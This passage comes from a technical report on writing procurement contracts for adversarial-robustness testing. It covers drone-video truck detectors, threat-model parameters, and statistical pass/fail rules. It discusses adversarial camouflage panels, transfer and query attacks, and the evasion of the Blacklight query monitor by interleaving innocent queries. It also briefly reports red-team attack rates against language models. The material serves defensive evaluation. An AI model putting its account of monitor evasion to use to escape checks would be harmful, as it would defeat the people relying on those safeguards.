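The size of the alteration doesn't affect the score. Raising ε takes no more time, skill or equipment, however much it raises the attack success rate. A 4-square-metre roof panel scores the same as a 1-square-metre one if the same print shop can make both.

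A buyer can avoid some of these problems by specifying a level for each factor instead of a total score. The Common Criteria allow this in a protection profile, a document that sets security requirements for a type of product. For the surrogate patch, the buyer could specify a proficient attacker with public information, standard equipment and one month. A laboratory could then no longer use the total score to exclude an attack within those limits, but the buyer would still have to set the panel size, the number of queries and the maximum success rate separately.

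## The threat-model parameters a contract must fix

The contract has to state the size of the panel a tester should print and the number of pictures to submit, because neither a threat tier nor a Common Criteria score specifies them. The earlier experiments suggest that the contract should also fix any parameter that, when changed alone, can move the attack success rate far enough to change a verdict. Most entries in the table meet that test.

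| Parameter | Unit or form | How a tester verifies it | What goes wrong if it is blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | The wrong output that counts, and for which objects | Compare the system's log with each object's known identity | Testers count different errors. With 5,000 queries, STROKE caused some wrong label on 95% of pictures and a chosen one on 43% |
| Knowledge of the model | Yes or no for the parameters, the architecture and any public model it came from | Check which files the test team received | The tester chooses the attacker. A defended ResNet-50 failed under 32% of white-box attacks and at most 7% of transfer attacks |
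| Knowledge of the training data | Yes or no, or the share the attacker has | Check the same list of files | Usually a smaller error. In RAND's experiment, the data moved the rate by 3 to 7 points |
| Knowledge of the defence | Yes or no for its design, parameters and random choices | Attack the whole system, defence included | A weak defence looks strong. DRIFT failed under about 15% of attacks that ignored it and 77% of those that took it into account |
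| Access and output | Who can submit inputs, and whether they see scores, labels or only behaviour | Record what the interface returns | The tester may use scores the enemy never sees, or do without scores the enemy has |
| Query budget | Pictures per target and in total, with flagged ones counted separately | Count them in the target's own log | The tester picks the cap. RayS succeeded on 13% of pictures with 100 queries and 38% with 500 |
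| Perturbation budget | ε and its norm, or area, position, height, angle and ground per pixel | Measure every altered picture or panel | Almost any verdict is possible. A roof decal worked on 69% of views below 30 metres and 4% above 50 |
| Attempt budget | Tries at the real goal for each case | Count tries, including every reading by an agent | The contractor quotes the rate per try. An attacker succeeded on 13% of tries against Claude Fable 5.1 but in 90% of coding scenarios |
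| Computing | Gradient steps, restarts and processor-hours | Double the effort and see whether the rate rises | The search stops early. At an ε of 2/255, DRIFT failed on about 7% of pictures when the attack averaged 5 runs and 24% when it averaged 20 |
| Person-hours | Team size, and hours for each case | Log the time to each first success | A system can withstand a two-hour attacker and fail against a four-hour one |
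| Attack methods | A minimum list, with freedom to add others | Reproduce each method's published result on a familiar model | The tester picks a weak method. With 100 queries, RayS succeeded on 13% of pictures and DPAttack on 50% |
| Unit of success | Frame, pass, scenario or mission | Have people check a sample of the scored results | The same events give different rates. FlyTrap's umbrella scored 54% per frame but worked in every flight against a known model |

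The contract also has to identify the system that these terms apply to. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, reviewed 74 studies and then surveyed 128 practitioners. They conclude that a robustness claim must name the thing under test, the conditions and the acceptance criterion. The practitioners added the outside models, data and services that a system depends on, which the researchers had not drawn from the literature. For a language model, these would include any older model that answers some of the requests. The surveyed practitioners found the resulting requirements sensible, but nobody has yet tried them in real audits to see whether they work.

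### Filling in the entries

"White-box", "gray-box" and "black-box" are too coarse to specify an attacker's knowledge in a contract. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye et al., 2018) avoids redefining such terms and lists what a defender might keep secret: the architecture, the parameters, the training algorithm, the training data and any random choices the system makes as it runs. If the parameters are secret, the list also covers whether outsiders can query the model and what they see when they do.

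A buyer needs a good reason to enter "no" for any of these. Carlini and colleagues recommend always assuming that the attacker knows the design of a defence. They accept a smaller secret if the defender can replace it easily and an attacker cannot extract it through queries. A random number drawn afresh for each image meets both conditions. The parameters of a drone's detector meet them less well, because a stolen set stays useful until the contractor has trained a new model and installed it across the fleet, and an enemy who captures a drone can use the detector's outputs to train a copy.

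A query budget sometimes needs to limit the number of different inputs as well as the total number of queries. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), which concerns attackers who copy a language model by training on its answers, sets a separate limit for each. With 1,000 queries, an attacker could send 1,000 different requests once each or ten requests 100 times each. Repeating a request helps only if the answer can vary, as a language model's can.

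A contract can also state an attack success rate and set the minimum number of attempts an attacker must need to reach it. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes this measure and predicts the number from a small test. The prediction saves money during development, but the buyer should still measure the rate directly at acceptance, as the results for Claude Opus 4.5 showed.

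A contract that limits computing should define the unit carefully. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing language models, records runs of the model, elapsed time and arithmetic operations separately, because an attack can score low on one measure and high on another. Nasr and colleagues give the example of GCG, a gradient attack that takes 500 steps with 512 runs of the model at each step, or 256,000 runs to write a text of 20 tokens. For this attack, a contract that allows "500 steps" permits 512 times as many runs as one that allows 500 queries.

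The contract should usually state the minimum computing the tester must use, and when the search may stop, rather than cap the attacker's computing. A cap on queries describes access the enemy cannot get, but nobody can stop an enemy from running a search for another week on private machines. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) plots the attack's success rate against the computing used and reads off the amount needed to reach a given rate. If the attack never reaches that rate, the method sets the amount to infinity, which a buyer should interpret only as more than the tester tried.

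An attack on a physical system can succeed at several levels. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of safety in models that predict the results of a machine's actions, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers report the deepest level of success they have demonstrated: inside the model, in its plan, in its action or in the real consequence. By that standard, a panel that lowers a detector's confidence has not hidden a truck if the operator still receives a report of it.

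For systems that make random choices, the contract must also fix how many errors in repeated trials count as a successful attack. Athalye and colleagues also scored their attacks on two such defences by counting an attack on an image as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten. A tester who accepted one error in ten would report a higher success rate for the same attack.

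### What a tier can supply

A tier can help fill in the knowledge and access entries, but only when combined with facts about how the developer protects the model. The contract should still state the resulting "yes" or "no". A tier may also help in choosing what team size to assume, but not how many hours the team gets.

The contract must give numbers for the query, perturbation and attempt budgets, the person-hours, the minimum computing power, the number of trials and the maximum success rate. It must describe in words the attacker's goal, the type of output, the attack methods and the unit of success. These descriptions depend mostly on the mission and the system, so the attacker's rank does not determine them.

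### Worst-case or realistic attackers

Researchers disagree about which values to choose for these parameters. Athalye and colleagues wrote that "it is not meaningful to restrict the computational power of an adversary artificially", for example to fewer than several thousand attack iterations. They argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes a second, if the attacks are equally successful.

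Athalye and colleagues examined nine newly published defences and found that seven relied on gradient masking. One of the seven resized and padded each picture at random before classifying it. Its designers reported 32.8 percent accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack, and it reduced accuracy to zero at an ε of 0.031.

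Worst-case testing also finds rare faults. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have just under a 0.1 percent chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion cases, but an enemy who searches for that failure can produce it on purpose. Secrecy is a poor substitute for worst-case testing because a system that relies on secrecy is at risk once the secret is out, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* warns.

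The opposing view is that these tests leave out getting access, the hard part of a real attack. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* examines a published attack on software that flags improper access to hospital records. The attack assumed a nurse or doctor with a full copy of the detection model. Even with only partial knowledge of the records, this attacker would have needed to know roughly 24,700 entries from a single week's log. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe about 140. Anyone with the necessary access could probably bypass the detector.

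Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn the objection into a calculation. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, p the share of inputs that are attacks, c_n the cost of an ordinary error and c_a the cost of a successful attack. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as other inputs. Leaving aside the cost of training, the two models break even when

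(1 − p) · z · c_n = p · (A − z) · c_a

A robust model is worth having only if the extra ordinary errors it makes cost less than the attacks it stops. If accuracy is 95 percent, attacks make up 1 percent of inputs, and an ordinary error costs as much as a successful attack, robustness must lower accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points to be worthwhile. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not pay for it.

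A military buyer can use the same equation and reach a different answer. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss of accuracy rises to 8.7 points. Raff and colleagues make an exception for governments, whose adversaries can be other states, and for companies that supply them. They also accept that robustness may be necessary when customers can take apart software on their own machines, as happened with an anti-virus product. An enemy who captures a drone has much the same access to its software.

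Raff and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for white-box attackers. This supports their case that laboratory tests exaggerate the danger, but a 33 percent success rate would still exceed a 20 percent limit.

Their side also points to what real attackers do. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* cites a study of phishing pages that evaded detection through blurring, cropping and misspelling, without any published attack algorithm. For network intrusion, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an earlier finding of no concrete evidence that real attackers had used gradients to avoid detection. But criminals who can succeed with simple methods have little reason to try harder ones, so their behavior is weak evidence of what an army at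 war would do.

An enemy can hide a truck by throwing a net over it, which is easier than using a printed panel. If the net also works better than the best panel, money spent on resisting panels may be wasted. A buyer should therefore test the system against both panels and ordinary camouflage, and compare the results before deciding how much to pay for robustness.

Monitoring is harder to judge. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* tested Blacklight, a detector that compares each query with the previous 50, on an adversarially trained classifier. It caught 93 of 100 attackers who used PGD and 87 of 100 who used Square Attack. Attackers who put more than about 35 rounds of innocent queries between the suspicious ones almost always succeeded. The paper argues that this takes time, and that an attacker who uses too few innocent rounds triggers the detector. Blacklight helps a defender who can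 respond, but it does not justify leaving queries out of the threat model.

A contract can resolve much of the dispute by specifying the enemy's private computing and its access to the system separately. Athalye and colleagues' remark is about computing, while the realists mostly object to assumed access. A contract can leave the enemy's own computers unrestricted and still assume it cannot query a drone in flight. The two sides do disagree about queries, which Athalye and colleagues think any compelling threat model should allow. They are right about a captured drone, but the realists are right about one in flight, because the enemy gets no answers from it.

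A buyer can also test the system against several attackers and report the results side by side, much as the National Academies committee proposed separate scenarios with and without a cyber break-in. The gap between the results shows how much the system's robustness depends on secrecy. Each attacker needs its own limit, because a contractor will advertise the best figure. The extra tests cost money, but they seem worthwhile for a system that an enemy may capture. A buyer who runs only a worst-case test could reject a detector that works well while its parameters are secret, and one who runs only a realistic test won't know how the system performs after a theft.

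### A sample requirement

This example is for a detector that finds military trucks in drone video. The values are illustrative, and a real buyer would adjust them to the camera and the mission.

> The delivered system shall report an unaltered truck in at least 90 percent of 10-second passes and make no more than one false report per flight hour. For each attacker below, the test shall show with 95 percent confidence that the attack success rate is below the stated limit. The test shall consist of 200 independent passes, using only cases where the system reported the same truck without the attack.

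| Term | Field attacker | Model thief |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The system never reports the truck during the pass | The same |
| Model | Public information, including any public model the contractor started from | Architecture and parameters |
| Training data | Public data only | All of it |
| Defence | Its design, but not its parameters | Its design and parameters, but not random values drawn in flight |
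| Access and queries | None | Unlimited queries to a private copy, with scores, and none to drones in flight |
| Alteration | One flat printed panel of up to 2 square metres, covering no more than half the roof and fixed before the flight | The same |
| View | From 30 to 120 metres up and within 45 degrees of the vertical, with each pixel covering no more than 5 centimetres of ground | The same |
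| Attempts | One panel and one pass per case | The same |
| Computing | At least 1,000 processor-hours, continuing until a doubling adds less than half a percentage point in simulation | The same |
| People | Two engineers for 20 working days | The same |
| Methods | Transfer attacks from defended and undefended surrogates, and an ordinary camouflage print | All of these, plus gradient attacks through the whole system and at least one query attack |
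| Limit | 20 percent | 40 percent |

The field attacker develops attacks on surrogate models and encounters the real system only when the drone arrives. Fenaux and colleagues regard this kind of attacker as the most realistic and threatening. The model thief knows far more but still has to print a panel, because stealing a model does not give control of a drone's video feed. Robustness against an intruder who could alter the feed would need a separate test.

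The limit for the thief is looser because the thief's advantage should last only until the buyer replaces the model. A buyer who cannot replace it quickly should set a lower limit. The minimum for ordinary performance and the maximum for false reports rule out detectors that miss most trucks even without an attack or report trucks everywhere. If the buyer also worries that the system could be made to mistake buses for trucks, that needs a separate test.

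Testers must also stay within these limits. If a tester hides the truck with a 4-square-metre panel, the buyer learns something useful, but the contractor has not failed. Carlini and colleagues apply the same rule to research, where an attack does not count as breaking a defence if it falls outside the defence's stated threat model.

### Two testers, two verdicts

Suppose a draft of this requirement leaves out the unit of success and says only that the field attacker may hide the truck no more than 20 percent of the time. Two testers could then both follow the contract and still disagree about the same 200 passes, which contain 60,000 frames. The panel hid the truck in 24,000 frames, but for the whole pass in only 30 passes. One tester counts frames, finds a success rate of 40 percent and rejects the system, while the other counts passes and finds 15 percent, which is under the limit.

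Failing to specify the attacker's knowledge has the same effect on real measurements. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* reports attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with ε at 8/255. The model classified 82.60 percent of images correctly without an attack.

| Tester's assumption | Attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate | Verdict at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
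| The attacker has the parameters | PGD | 51.59% | 37.5% | Fail |
| The attacker can only query the model | Square Attack | 81.32% | 1.5% | Pass |

Naming the attack is not enough either. In a second test of the same classifier, the researchers let each attack continue until it worked, and Square Attack succeeded in all 100 trials after an average of 72 queries. Repeated rounds may have let the changes to the images build up beyond 8/255, which a tester would notice only by measuring the final images.

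### From 30 successes in 200 trials to a verdict

Thirty successes in 200 passes is 15 percent, but the true rate could be higher and the tester could have been lucky. The exact one-sided 95 percent upper bound, u, is the true rate at which a test would produce 30 or fewer successes only 5 percent of the time. It solves

Σ C(200, k) · uᵏ · (1 − u)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed from k = 0 to 30

where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 200 passes succeed. The answer is 19.8 percent, so the system passes against the field attacker with almost nothing to spare. One more success would raise the bound to 20.3 percent and fail it. For the thief's 40 percent limit, the same calculation allows 68 successes.

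This rule protects the buyer, because a system with a true rate of 20 percent or more has less than a 5 percent chance of passing. It can disadvantage the contractor, because a system with a true rate of 15 percent meets the requirement but would fail a 200-pass test nearly half the time.

| Independent trials | Most successes allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 15% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 10% |
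|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 35% | 88% |
| 200 | 30 | 55% | 99% |
| 400 | 66 | 82% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 178 | 99% | Almost 100% |

A contractor can respond by building a better system or by paying for a longer test. The two sides should agree beforehand on the number of trials and on what happens after a failure. A system with a true rate of exactly 20 percent passes the 200-trial test about 4 percent of the time, but if the contractor can take the test three times, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 12 percent.

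The calculation also assumes that trials are independent, meaning that when the system's success rate is known, the result of one trial does not help predict the result of another. Frames from a single pass are not independent, and ten passes over the same truck, with the same panel at the same hour, may not be much closer to independent.

Suppose the testers prepare 20 combinations of truck, site, lighting and panel, and fly each one ten times. If all ten passes over a combination always give the same result, the test really contains 20 trials. Thirty successful passes then amount to 3 successes in 20, and the upper bound is 34 percent. In less extreme cases, a common approximation for the effective number of trials is

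n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where n is the number of passes, m the number in each group and ρ the correlation between passes in the same group. With ρ at 0.3, the 200 passes are worth about 54. Eight successes in 54 is still about 15 percent, but the upper bound is 25 percent, and the system fails.

The testers should therefore change the truck, the site and the lighting as often as they can, and analyse the results by group where they cannot. They also need several separately designed patterns. If every pass uses the same pattern, the result measures only that pattern, and a different design by the same team might do much better. The testers must choose the pattern for each case before the flight, because the attacker in the requirement gets only one attempt.

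In tests of a language model, each scenario normally counts as one independent trial, so 200 tries at one scenario are a single attack with an attempt budget of 200. Anthropic's coding tests used 40 scenarios. With that many, a test could show an attack success rate below 20 percent only if the attacker succeeded in no more than three scenarios.
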